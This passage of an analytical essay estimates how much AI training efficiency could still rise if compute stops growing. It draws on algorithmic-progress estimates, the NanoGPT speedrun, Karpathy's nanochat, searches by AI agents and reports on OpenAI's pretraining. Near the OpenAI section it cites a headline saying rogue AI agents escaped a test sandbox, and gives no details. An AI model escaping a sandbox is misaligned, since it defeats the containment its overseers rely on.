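
A = (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β)

A rate of threefold a year means that g₀ = ln 3, or about 1.10.

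| Years into the plateau | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | Old trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 5 | 14 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 243 |

Efficiency keeps rising in every column, but its growth rate soon falls to less than half of what it was before the plateau. With β at 1, efficiency grows about 34% in the third year, compared with 200% a year before the plateau. Whitfill's estimate of how time horizons respond to effective compute implies that a 4.3-fold gain would roughly double the length of task that models can do. That doubling would take three years, whereas from 2019 to 2025 the length doubled every seven months.

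Whitfill and colleagues could ignore this gradual slowdown because compute was growing so fast. Any gap between the growth rate of efficiency and its long-run value closes at a rate of λ times the growth rate of experimental compute, E. If λ is 1 and E triples each year, half the gap closes in under eight months, which hardly matters in a forecast that runs for years. If E stops growing, the long-run growth rate of efficiency is zero and the actual rate falls toward it ever more slowly, so all the remaining efficiency growth happens during the slowdown they ignored.

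Estimates of β itself are hard to find. Whitfill and colleagues cite a figure of 0.95 for the ratio λ/β at OpenAI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) get a ratio of about 1 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research inputs, both roughly threefold a year. If we assume, reasonably, that doubling the number of experiments at most doubles the pace of research, then λ is no higher than 1 and β is at most about 1.05. If many experiments duplicate one another and λ is only 0.5, β is about 0.5. So if the threefold rate is right, the first two columns of the table are more plausible than the third.

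A different rate of past progress would also change β, because the ratio comes from past growth. Suppose experimental compute grew threefold a year and λ is 1. If efficiency had been growing tenfold a year, β would be about 0.48, and three years of flat compute would bring a 21-fold gain, compared with 1,000-fold if the trend had continued. Efficiency's growth rate would still halve in the first 11 months, just as it would if efficiency had been growing threefold a year, because βg₀ always equals λ times the past growth rate of E. If λ is 0.5, halving takes 22 months.

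These estimates all assume that labs don't take chips away from experiments. To make its final runs four times as long in 2024, OpenAI would have had to cut its other research compute by about a third. With β and λ both at 1, a cut that size would lower the three-year gain in efficiency from 4.3 to 3.2.

### Progress that came from growing compute

The slowdown could be sharper than the equation implies if much of the measured progress did not come from new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for Epoch AI's estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The changes they included explain a factor of 3,360. Switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer contributed a factor of 352, correcting Kaplan's advice on model size contributed 3.7, and the other changes contributed 2.6. The first two changes improve efficiency more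 in larger training runs, and together they make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

Byrnes gives an example of why this matters. Suppose nobody improved the transformer between 2018 and 2025, but its efficiency advantage over LSTMs grew from N times at 2018 scale to 10N times at 2025 scale. Researchers who compared each year's models with an LSTM would record a further tenfold efficiency gain, or about 39% a year.

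A plateau would end gains of this kind, and progress without them is much slower. At small scale, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested multiply to a gain of about 76-fold over the eleven years, or 1.5-fold a year, when combined with published estimates for better data, tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs. If progress at a fixed scale has been that slow, the plateau equation gives a gain of only about 1.7-fold in three years, again assuming that λ is 1 and that experimental compute tripled each year before the plateau.

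That is probably too pessimistic if compute levels off at today's scale. A new design as good as the transformer would deliver its full benefit in the first large run that used it. But it would be hard to recognise, because changes of this kind can look unimpressive in small tests, as Gundlach and colleagues note. A shortage of chips would therefore make such changes harder to discover as well as less rewarding.

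The 88% is uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the reconstruction extends the results to runs with more than 10,000 times the compute. The reconstruction also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference between LSTMs and transformers by 25% in either direction, the two large changes still made up most of the total. But no one has repeated the experiments or the extrapolation near commercial scale.

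The same reconstruction gives a rough idea of how much past progress came from correcting mistakes. The only corrected mistake it includes is Kaplan's advice, and that correction accounts for 16% of the total on a logarithmic scale, or about 11% with the corrected Chinchilla coefficients. It leaves out unpublished bug fixes, which could explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000, though Gundlach and colleagues also attribute that gap to data, tokenizers and errors in their own extrapolation. Even if fixes explained the whole gap, they would have contributed far less than the transformer.

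### The ceiling on fixes

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is also sceptical of fast rates. He credits changes to the core learning algorithm with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer and the correction of Kaplan's advice. He treats better data separately and doesn't estimate its overall effect.

He also considers separately what he calls optimizations, meaning work that fits the code to particular chips and a particular model, such as faster routines, lower-precision numbers and better ways to divide a model among chips. He guesses that such work could make training 20 times as efficient if it started from a hasty first version. Many months later, with the easy improvements gone, perhaps another threefold gain would remain. He doesn't believe that optimizations could deliver a tenfold gain every two years indefinitely, because utilization cannot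 exceed 100% and a number takes up at least one bit.

Amodei's figure of fourfold a year would compound to a factor of about 16,000 over seven years, and Byrnes suspects that it counts some gains twice. Suppose a developer uses its chips at 60% of their peak speed, buys more, and sees utilization fall to 40% on the larger cluster. If its engineers then get back to 60%, they might well report a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting that gain twice by adding it. Byrnes admits that he has no experience of training language models and that Amodei knows far more about it, so his numbers are best read as guesses, though the point about double counting doesn't depend on them.

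In Whitfill's equation, efficiency can rise without limit. That may be fair for new methods, but bugs and wrong settings can't waste more compute than a run uses, so the gain from fixing them is limited. Suppose that fixes could still make a leading developer's training three times as efficient, and that each year its engineers achieve half of the remaining gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total gain would be 1.7-fold after one year, 2.3-fold after two and 2.6-fold after three. Fixes would add only 15% in the third year. The threefold figure is Byrnes's guess and the pace is illustrative, but any process with a ceiling slows down in a similar way.

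### More time to debug the same setup

Engineers have never had long to work on one setup. In Byrnes's account, optimization work never runs out because the chips and the models keep changing. During a plateau, the people who now adapt training code to each new generation of chips could look for faults in code they already know. They could also compare a new run with several earlier ones on the same machines, which would make a bug that wastes 5% of the compute easier to spot. This would bring developers closer to the ceiling, perhaps sooner than in the example above, but would not raise it.

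A compute plateau might also hamper experiments less than Whitfill's equation implies. Cunningham and colleagues write that nobody knows whether larger training runs require larger experiments. If they do, developers have used much of their growing research compute just to keep tests reasonably close in size to the final run. Once the final run stops growing, the same chips could run the same number of realistic tests each year. If only the size of the tests relative to the final run mattered, research compute would in effect have been flat for years, and the plateau would not slow progress at all. Relative size is unlikely to be all that matters, since many useful experiments are small, but its possible importance is still a good reason to doubt that freezing E would slow progress as much as the equation predicts. Developers that lengthened their final runs would lose some of this advantage,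 because their tests would again be small in comparison.

### Research by AI systems

AI systems can add research labour even if the number of chips is fixed, because a better model does more useful work on the same hardware. In the version of Whitfill's equation that includes labour, if experiments stay flat and the research staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, progress settles at about 1.35-fold a year instead of fading away. If AI tools tripled the effective amount of labour every year, progress would settle at about twofold a year. Both results assume that labour has two thirds of the weight and that more labour can always make up for a lack of experiments.

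By 2026 there was some evidence, mostly from AI developers themselves, that AI systems were adding labour on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the gain at roughly fourfold. The lines of code each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and self-reported productivity is not much better, but all these figures suggest a substantial gain.

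According to Cunningham and colleagues, reports by Anthropic and OpenAI show that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, such as making a piece of code run faster, but have low pass rates on complex debugging problems. AI systems may therefore be most useful for improvements that have a clear score and limited room for gains, and less useful for finding a silent fault like the one in SmolLM3, where the engineers first had to realise that something was wrong.

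Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of uneven help a source of "growth spurts". If two parts of training each use half the compute and AI systems improve only one of them, the total gain can't exceed twofold, however good that part becomes. Progress speeds up for a while and then depends on the part AI systems can't improve.

They also estimate whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips or people. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. For that to happen, they calculate that each additional point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From the gains that engineers report, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising.

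Their numbers can also go into the plateau equation, with total research effort in place of experimental compute. A threefold gain in efficiency corresponds to about seven points on the index. At 9% a point, research becomes about 1.9 times as productive, but it would have to become three times as productive for progress to sustain itself. This feedback multiplies β by about 0.4. The three-year gain then rises from 4.3-fold to about 8-fold if β was 1, and from 7-fold to about 12-fold if it was 0.5. AI research labour could therefore nearly double the gain during a plateau, but that is still well short of the 27-fold gain on trend.

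Those estimates are probably too high, because the 9% comes from the productivity of engineers. An engineer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for chips to test it. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, each further gain in labour achieves less, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt to measure this substitution as inconclusive. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, because more work is lost or repeated when developers put more agents on a problem.

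However, two members of Cunningham's team write in a note for METR (2026) that they do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their own calibration "very loose". If the 9% rose above 15% and stayed there, efficiency growth would keep accelerating even on a fixed stock of chips, and the estimates in every column of the plateau table would be too low.

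AI agents that do research also need chips to run. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started below 1%, so the increase may have taken little compute from the company's experiments while its total compute was still growing. Once total compute stops growing, any further increase would leave fewer chips for experiments. Running models more efficiently would ease this conflict because the same chips could support more agents, but those agents would also produce more ideas to test.

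## Checking against cases where compute stayed fixed or fell

No large AI company has yet operated with a fixed stock of chips, but some smaller projects have had to get more out of the same machines, and OpenAI seems to have trained one of its leading models with less compute than the model before it. These cases offer a rough check on the threefold annual progress assumed above.

### Eight chips and a fixed target

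The best-documented case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Every contestant uses eight H100 chips and the same web text, and the model must reach a loss of 3.28 on text held back from training. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) lists the records. The contest started from a 45-minute run by Andrej Karpathy, which trained a model with 124 million parameters.

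By March 2026, according to METR (2026), 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes. In May, a student team described a further record of 81.2 seconds (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). The table shows a selection of records, and its last column compares each with the record immediately before it, which may not be in the table.

| Date | Minutes | Main change | Kind of change | Speed-up |
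|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 | Karpathy's run | – | – |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 | Learning rate, encoding of word order | Setting and known method | 1.43 |
| 4 Oct 2024 | 24.9 | Muon optimizer | New method | 1.26 |
| 14 Oct 2024 | 15.2 | Updated model design | Mostly known methods | 1.47 |
| 18 Oct 2024 | 12.0 | Newer version of PyTorch | Software update | 1.09 |
| 19 Nov 2024 | 5.03 | FlexAttention, longer stretches of text | Software and method | 1.43 |
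| 4 Jan 2025 | 3.4 | Lower limit on output scores | Setting | 1.05 |
| 26 Jan 2025 | 2.93 | Smaller batches | Setting | 1.02 |
| 13 July 2025 | 2.90 | Newer version of PyTorch | Software update | 1.02 |
| 24 Oct 2025 | 2.35 | NorMuon, a variant of Muon | New method | 1.01 |
| March 2026 | 1.43 | 77th record | – | – |
| May 2026 | 1.35 | Adjustable correction to attention | Adapted method | 1.01 |

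In the first eight months the record time fell 15-fold. Nobody set another record for almost four months, and in July 2025 the time was still close to three minutes. Then it fell by a fifth in three months, as *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes. From January 2025 to May 2026 training became 2.2 times as fast, or about 1.8 times a year. (This uses the organisers' later timing of the January record, 3.01 minutes, because they changed the timing rules and updated the software.)

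So gains did slow, but not as smoothly as the plateau equation predicts. In the five months from October 2025 to March 2026, contestants made training 1.6 times as fast, a bigger gain than in the previous nine months. Someone looking at the contest in May 2025 could easily have concluded that there was little left to find.

A year later, improvements were again hard to find. The student team tried a couple of dozen changes to the optimizer, the schedule and the model's design, and most of them made things worse. The one that worked changed attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Part of what attention adds to a token is information the token already carries, and the team gave the model 36 adjustable numbers that control how much of this to remove. The loss fell just enough for them to cut 30 of 1,440 training steps, which saved 0.6 seconds. djdumpling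 calls the existing code a "tight local optimum" because changing almost any part of it does harm. Even so, the record kept falling. According to a single unconfirmed post collected in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), work with AI systems cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June.

### Where the speed came from

Jordan's list describes each record in a few words, which is enough to roughly sort the 40 improvements up to October 2025 by their main change.

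| Kind of change | Records | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Methods (model design and optimizer) | 14 | 3.84 |
| Faster code, lower precision, software updates | 10 | 1.43 |
| Retuned settings alone | 2 | 1.07 |
| Several kinds together | 14 | 3.35 |
| Bug fixes | 0 | – |

These factors multiply to 19.7, slightly more than the overall gain of 19.2 because the re-timing added a few seconds. Retuning contributed more than a factor of 1.07, since it was also part of many mixed records, including the first.

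Most of the methods were new only to this code. METR sorted the records by where each idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7 to the total 31-fold gain, adapted ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. A leading developer would already be using most of the borrowed techniques, so it could not expect that 6.7-fold gain again. Over 22 months, the inventions alone amount to about 1.3-fold a year, and inventions and adaptations together to about 2.4-fold, both below the threefold rate assumed earlier. Sorting ideas into "adapted" and "invented" took judgement, and an AI model helped to do it, so I would not rely on the difference between those two rates.

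Faster code contributed little. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by a member of Gundlach's team, estimates that everything other than a reduction in operations made training only about 1.1 times as fast over the whole contest. An early copy of the project's page, Ecosyste.ms' *NanoGPT (124M) in 3 minutes*, supports this. By January 2025, the record run needed 0.73 billion tokens, down 14-fold from the 10 billion in Karpathy's run, and the time had fallen 15-fold. The factor of 1.43 in the table is probably higher because some of the engineering only removed time that new methods had added. For example, Muon needs extra calculations at every step, and a record two weeks after its introduction came from spreading them over the eight chips.

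### Bugs that the contestants missed

No record up to October 2025 consisted of a bug fix, but the code contained bugs. An AI agent called Station, which shares the credit for the 72nd record, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting named window_size. Human contestants had missed this for months. The record also included a change to the learning rate and a new order of training on short texts, so there is no separate figure for the bug's effect.

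The effect of another fault is easier to estimate. In May 2025 Jordan re-timed an old record with newer software and also changed some constants used to convert part of the model to 8-bit numbers. He expected a slight improvement. The next four records inherited the change, and at least two of them reached a loss of 3.281 instead of 3.28. These records were exempt from the usual statistical tests because they were only meant to make the code faster. One contestant tested them anyway and found the shortfall. Jordan thinks his constants were the likely cause.

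In djdumpling's measurements of the 2026 code, removing 30 steps saves 1.64 seconds out of 80.4 and raises the loss by 0.00375. At that rate, an excess loss of 0.001 is equivalent to about half a percent of the training time. Two of the four records were improvements of only 0.4%, so the fault was large enough to cancel either of them.

Faults survived in this code even though dozens of people were reading it and competing to speed it up. They may well survive in commercial training code too, which is far larger and closed to outsiders. But only one fault here did measurable harm, and the harm was tiny. The contest offers no example of a bug fix that made training even 1.5 times as fast.

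### How far the speedrun carries over

The contest fixes the number of chips in each run, but not the total that contestants use for trials. One attempt at the May 2026 record takes eight chips for 81 seconds, or about 0.18 chip-hours, plus several minutes to compile the code, so contestants can try almost any idea. A developer whose compute had stopped growing could not repeat its largest run even twice to see whether a change had helped, and would depend on the kind of small trials that have misled developers before.

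Many of the gains carry over to somewhat larger models. When Jordan applied the small-model recipe of January 2025 to a model with 350 million parameters, training time fell 12-fold, from 5.8 hours to 29 minutes, compared with 15-fold for the small model. An earlier recipe, which had made the small model train almost four times as fast, matched the largest GPT-2 model (1.5 billion parameters) on HellaSwag at 40% of the cost of Karpathy's version, a 2.5-fold gain. Jordan accepts that some of the tricks are unlikely to work at much larger sizes, and nobody has tested the whole set near the size of a commercial model.

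Some changes that fail in the contest might also help a developer that lengthened its runs. Several optimizers failed for the student team because they need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, and the whole run is shorter than that.

### GPT-2 for $73

Karpathy's nanochat project holds performance fixed and lets everything else change. In 2019 OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 model for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices, for about $43,000. In January 2026 Karpathy reported in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* that nanochat had beaten GPT-2's average score on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training on eight H100s. This cost $73, about one six-hundredth of the 2019 cost.

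Much of that saving came from better chips, which a plateau would rule out. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests a split that would fit the total:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better data | 8 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimizations for the chips and the model | 2.5 |

He says he did not check this in detail. Without the hardware, the factors multiply to 100, or about 1.9-fold a year. The post on "dark energy" puts the hardware improvement nearer to tenfold, which would leave a factor of 60 for everything else. The annual rate would then drop only to 1.8-fold, so the conclusion does not depend much on which hardware estimate is right.

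The data factor is harder to estimate. The 22 tests measure knowledge and reasoning, and the January model learned from text selected for its educational value, so the gain might be smaller on other tasks. Some of the gain may also come from correcting how OpenAI used its data. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times over, and could have done much better with a larger dataset of the same quality. The post attributes a factor of perhaps 2 to 4 to the quality of the text, out of roughly 10 for data and its use together, which would leave a factor of 2.5 to 5 for what amounts to a wrong setting. These are guesses about an old and poorly documented run, but they suggest that a single bad choice about data can waste more compute than most of the bugs described earlier.

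After January, Karpathy kept the eight chips and the target fixed and tried to reduce the time. nanochat's *Leaderboard* describes the first five runs, and he described the sixth in a Hacker News comment.

| Date in 2026 | Hours | Main change | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | Starting point | – |
| 2 February | 2.91 | 8-bit arithmetic | 1.04 |
| 5 February | 2.76 | Larger batches | 1.05 |
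| Early March | 2.02 | Different training text | 1.37 |
| 9 March | 1.80 | First search by AI agents | 1.12 |
| 14 March | 1.65 | Second search by AI agents | 1.09 |

The larger batches corrected a wrong setting. Karpathy had chosen the old batch size on a 12-layer model and kept it for a 26-layer model, which trains better with batches twice as large. The new training text helped far more than any other change, though he had already tried three other datasets without success.

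Training became 1.8 times as fast in six and a half weeks. That pace doesn't seem to have lasted, since a machine-written summary by RepoPilot still dates the latest entry to 14 March. Karpathy may have turned to other work, so this is weak evidence that the improvements had run out.

He also left at least one oddity unexplained. The order of the files mattered even though the documents in the new dataset were supposed to be fully shuffled, and the default order was one of the worse ones. He noted that he would look into it later and accepted the run because it beat GPT-2 anyway. A commercial team with a deadline might well do the same.

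### What AI agents found in the code

In the first of the two searches, Karpathy let an AI agent experiment on a small version of nanochat for two days. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made training a larger model 11% faster, an average of about half a percent per change.

Karpathy described some of these changes in a post, paraphrased in gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*. His code normalised the numbers that attention compares but lacked a multiplier to sharpen the result, so attention was spread too thinly. A group of embedding tables had no regularization, such as weight decay, to which he commented "oops". He had also forgotten to tune how far back some layers could look. Other improvements came from adjusting the optimizer, the weight decay schedule and the initial weights.

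By that account, at least three of the agent's 20 changes corrected oversights. Nobody seems to have published a full count, or measured how much of the 11% improvement from all 20 changes came from correcting oversights. In the terms used here, all three were wrong settings or missing parts rather than implementation bugs, because the program did what Karpathy had written. He is a very experienced engineer, and he made these oversights in only about a thousand lines of code, so most training code plausibly contains a few.

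Karpathy told the second search to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents produced more tuning and some changes to the model's design that were new to nanochat. One of these, a "smear gate" that passes information from each token to the next, had been in the speedrun since September 2025, so part of this gain came from catching up with published work.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger search on code that people had already tuned heavily. Two AI agents spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun in which contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps. The agents did about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 chip-hours. At the end of the two weeks, the best human result was 2,990 steps and the better agent's was 2,930, or 2% fewer.

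The agents were good at trying many values of a setting and at combining known techniques. When their instructions required new ideas, none of their attempts beat the baseline. They kept adding components and rarely tested whether an old one still helped. When Prime Intellect had them prune the best recipe, removing harmful parts saved about 20 more steps. They also sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning the learning rate, so they may have thrown away good ideas.

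Agents found gains of 12% and then 9% in code that one person had assembled, but only 2% in code that many people had already been competing to improve. The remaining gain evidently depends on how much attention the code has already had. Commercial developers employ many people to tune their training code, which suggests a gain towards the low end for settings that take little compute to test. This is weaker evidence about settings that only matter in very large runs, because no one can run 700 experiments at that scale.

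### GPT-5 and a smaller training budget

Training compute fell in one case among the leading models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was better on most tasks. This is an outside estimate, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

Epoch AI attributed this to a change of method. OpenAI had recently learned to get large gains from reinforcement learning, which still used little compute compared with pretraining. Adding more reinforcement learning to a smaller model could improve it faster than doing another very large pretraining run. A developer can make that switch only once. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

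GPT-5 is a poor guide to a compute plateau because only the final training run got smaller. OpenAI's total computing power was still growing fast, and it could use the additional chips to test methods and generate training data. GPT-5 also often reasons at length before answering, so some of the improvement users saw came from compute used after training.

GPT-5 also matched xAI's Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the compute. If we take that comparison at face value, xAI could have become up to five times more compute-efficient by adopting OpenAI's methods, with no additional chips. Some of the gap may come from Grok 4's reinforcement learning, which used about as much compute as its pretraining. If the last part of that training brought little improvement, xAI could have skipped it with almost no loss. Either way, the comparison shows how much a company that is behind might recover, but it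 doesn't measure how much waste was left in GPT-5.

### OpenAI's pretraining repairs

The closest thing to a test of Goedecke's idea at a leading developer is a set of press reports about OpenAI. In late 2025, The Decoder summarised a report by The Information about an internal memo from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Google had just released Gemini 3, and Altman praised its recent work on pretraining. The report added that OpenAI had struggled with its own pretraining, and that some optimizations had stopped working as it scaled up GPT-5. It also said that a new model, codenamed Shallotpeat, was meant to fix bugs in the pretraining process. That last claim comes from one unnamed person, and the report does not describe the bugs or how much harm they had done.

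The Information then reported on another model, Garlic. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told colleagues that it compared well with Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on internal tests of coding and reasoning. These results don't show that the repairs meant for Shallotpeat worked, because Garlic may not have contained them, and OpenAI could have achieved the same scores with better data or more reinforcement learning.

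Altman has since confirmed part of the story. In a 2026 interview with TIME, quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox*, he listed pretraining research among the company's missteps and said "we fell behind where we wanted to be". He didn't mention bugs in the quoted remarks. Faulty code could have put OpenAI behind, but so could its decision to put its best people and most of its chips into reasoning models.

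The timing fits a successful repair. METR found that the loss of OpenAI's pretrained models began to fall about seven times faster in early 2026, a few months after the reports about Shallotpeat. However, OpenAI was also planning to spend roughly $50 billion on computing power that year, so its compute was also growing. Outsiders don't know how much compute each model used, so they can't separate the effect of the repairs from that of the additional chips. I think the reports make it likely that OpenAI had real faults in its pretraining and worked on them, but they can't be used to estimate how large the gain was.

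### Software tuning outside AI

Computer scientists faced a similar question when ordinary processors began to improve more slowly. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argued that programmers could make up for some of the slowdown by writing more efficient software. Its main example multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on a single computer with 18 processor cores.

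A simple program in Python took about seven hours. Rewriting it in Java made it 11 times as fast, and rewriting it in C gave another factor of 4.4. Dividing the work among the processor's cores gave a factor of 7.8, and reorganising it so that the processor fetched data from memory less often gave a factor of 18. Using the processor's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once, gave factors of 3.5 and 2.7 in two rounds of changes. The final version took 0.41 seconds on the same machine, which made it more than 60,000 times as fast as the first.

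This example gives only limited support to the view that ordinary inefficiency can hide enormous gains, because the first version was extremely wasteful. The last version reached about 40% of the machine's peak speed, so further tuning of the same calculation could have made it at most 2.5 times as fast. Training code for large models is already at that level, since Meta reached 38% to 43% with Llama 3.1, and the libraries that such code relies on have long used the techniques in the example. Leiserson and colleagues expected gains from software to come irregularly and to shrink as programmers worked through each application.

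The example also has an advantage over model training. The product of two matrices has one correct answer, so a programmer can check after every change that the program still works and immediately see how much time the change saved.

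## Adding up the residual gain: a worked estimate

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) predicts a period of easy gains once compute stops growing, from no longer botching training runs and from training for longer. The essay gives no combined figure, but it suggests a limit on the gain from fixing mistakes. A developer that wasted more than three quarters of its compute at the largest scale could instead have trained at a quarter of that scale until it had worked out the problems, so fixing mistakes in large runs should gain at most a factor of about four.

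Nobody seems to have published a total. The totals below are a calculation from stated inputs, some of which are judgements.

### The three inputs

The comparison starts from a run of the usual length, using the methods known on the day the plateau begins. For a model released later,

gain in effective compute = increase in run length × efficiency of the method when the run starts × extra repairs

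A training run uses the methods available when it starts, so an 18-month run that finishes three years into the plateau uses methods from the middle of that period.

**Run length.** In the low case, developers start with seven-month runs, the length Epoch AI's trend implies for late 2026, and competition keeps them from going beyond nine months. In the middle case, they also start at seven months but extend runs to 12 months in the first year and 18 months by the third. In the high case, they extend runs to the same lengths but start at three months, about as long as GPT-4 took to train.

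The middle case assumes that efficiency was growing threefold a year before the plateau and that this growth then fades according to Whitfill's equation, with β and λ both set to 1. One comparison in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* supports about that rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which implies progress of two- to fivefold a year. The low case uses twofold, the bottom of the two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The high case keeps the threefold rate but sets β and λ to 0.5, so growth fades more slowly.

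**Extra repairs.** The trend in algorithmic progress already includes the repairs that developers routinely make. But Redwood Research points out that companies keep moving to larger clusters, get only one or a few attempts at each maximum scale, and scale up again by the time they have learned to train well. If new mistakes waste a third of the compute in every generation, the trend doesn't include the gain from eliminating that waste. A plateau in compute would let developers eliminate some of it.

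The middle value for these repairs is a 1.3-fold gain. Raising utilization from 43% to 50% would give 1.16, and a search as productive as Karpathy's first with AI agents would multiply that by 1.12. Utilization is included here because algorithmic progress is measured by operations performed, which leaves out any gain from reducing the time chips sit idle. Epoch AI found that utilization rose only about 1.1-fold a year across 22 models, with an interval that includes no rise. The low value is 1, meaning no gain, and the high value is 2, which assumes that faults waste half the compute. The estimate also assumes that developers make half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) in the first year and all of it by the third.

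### The totals

The last column converts each total into months of progress at the earlier rate. The totals use unrounded inputs.

| Years into the plateau | Case | Run length in months | Increase in run length | Method at start of run | Extra repairs | Total gain | Months of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 7 to 9 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | Middle | 7 to 12 | 1.71 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 2.0 | 3 |
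| 1 | High | 3 to 12 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 5.7 | 8 |
| 3 | Low | 7 to 9 | 1.29 | 2.19 | 1.00 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 3 | Middle | 7 to 18 | 2.57 | 2.65 | 1.30 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 3 | High | 3 to 18 | 6.00 | 3.33 | 2.00 | 40 | 16 |
| 5 | Low | 7 to 9 | 1.29 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 3.8 | 7 |
| 5 | Middle | 7 to 18 | 2.57 | 4.85 | 1.30 | 16 | 12 |
| 5 | High | 3 to 18 | 6.00 | 8.54 | 2.00 | 100 | 21 |

In the middle case, five years of a compute plateau produce roughly as much progress as one year did before it. On a logarithmic scale, longer runs and extra repairs account for just over half of the three-year gain, and new methods and routine fixes account for the rest. The high case requires everything to go well at once, so it is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

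Users would notice somewhat more progress at first. A model released on the day the plateau began would have used methods that were seven months old. If efficiency had been improving threefold a year, the methods available that day would be 1.9 times as efficient. The next models would benefit from that improvement, but developers would have made it while compute was still growing.

### Converting to years of earlier progress

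If training compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grew 15-fold a year. At that rate, the middle total of 8.9 equals ln 8.9 / ln 15, or 0.8 years of growth. For the low case, the divisor is ln 10 because efficiency grew only twofold a year. Redwood Research uses a similar conversion when it equates a fourfold gain with about half a year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, still estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Across that interval, the middle result varies only from 9 to 11 months. The recent rate is less certain than the interval implies. Data on the largest closed models have been scarce since early 2025, and Epoch AI notes a year in which capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. If compute had been growing only 2.5-fold a year,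 the middle gain would be worth 13 months.

Test results allow two rough checks. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points, so an 8.9-fold gain would add about 14 points, or about a year of progress. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The second check uses METR's time horizons. Based on the relationship Whitfill and colleagues estimate, the same gain would let models do tasks 2.7 times as long. An increase of that size took about 10 months at the 2019–2025 rate. The three conversions share some of their data, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

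### Ways to get the sum wrong

Each row below repeats the middle three-year calculation with one error in it.

| Error | With the error | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a separate threefold gain from fixes | 20 | 8.9 |
| Counting the longer run as a new gain every year | 59 | 8.9 |
| Using a catch-up rate of 16-fold a year | 39 | 8.9 |
| Letting progress continue at threefold a year | 17 | 8.9 |
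| Giving an 18-month run the newest method | 14 | 8.9 |
| Releasing models as often as before without cutting experiments | 8.9 | 7.9 |

Gains from fixes are easy to count twice, because two estimates can each be right and still overlap. Byrnes's guess that further optimizations would give a threefold gain could be correct, but the measured rate of algorithmic progress already includes gains of that kind. Redwood Research makes the same objection to people who expected progress to jump once companies bought better tasks for reinforcement learning. Better tasks had probably driven much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so companies would need more of them just to stay on trend.

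The second error implies an absurdly long training run. Going from 7 months to 18 is a 2.57-fold increase, and repeating that increase every year for three years would require a run of 119 months, or almost ten years.

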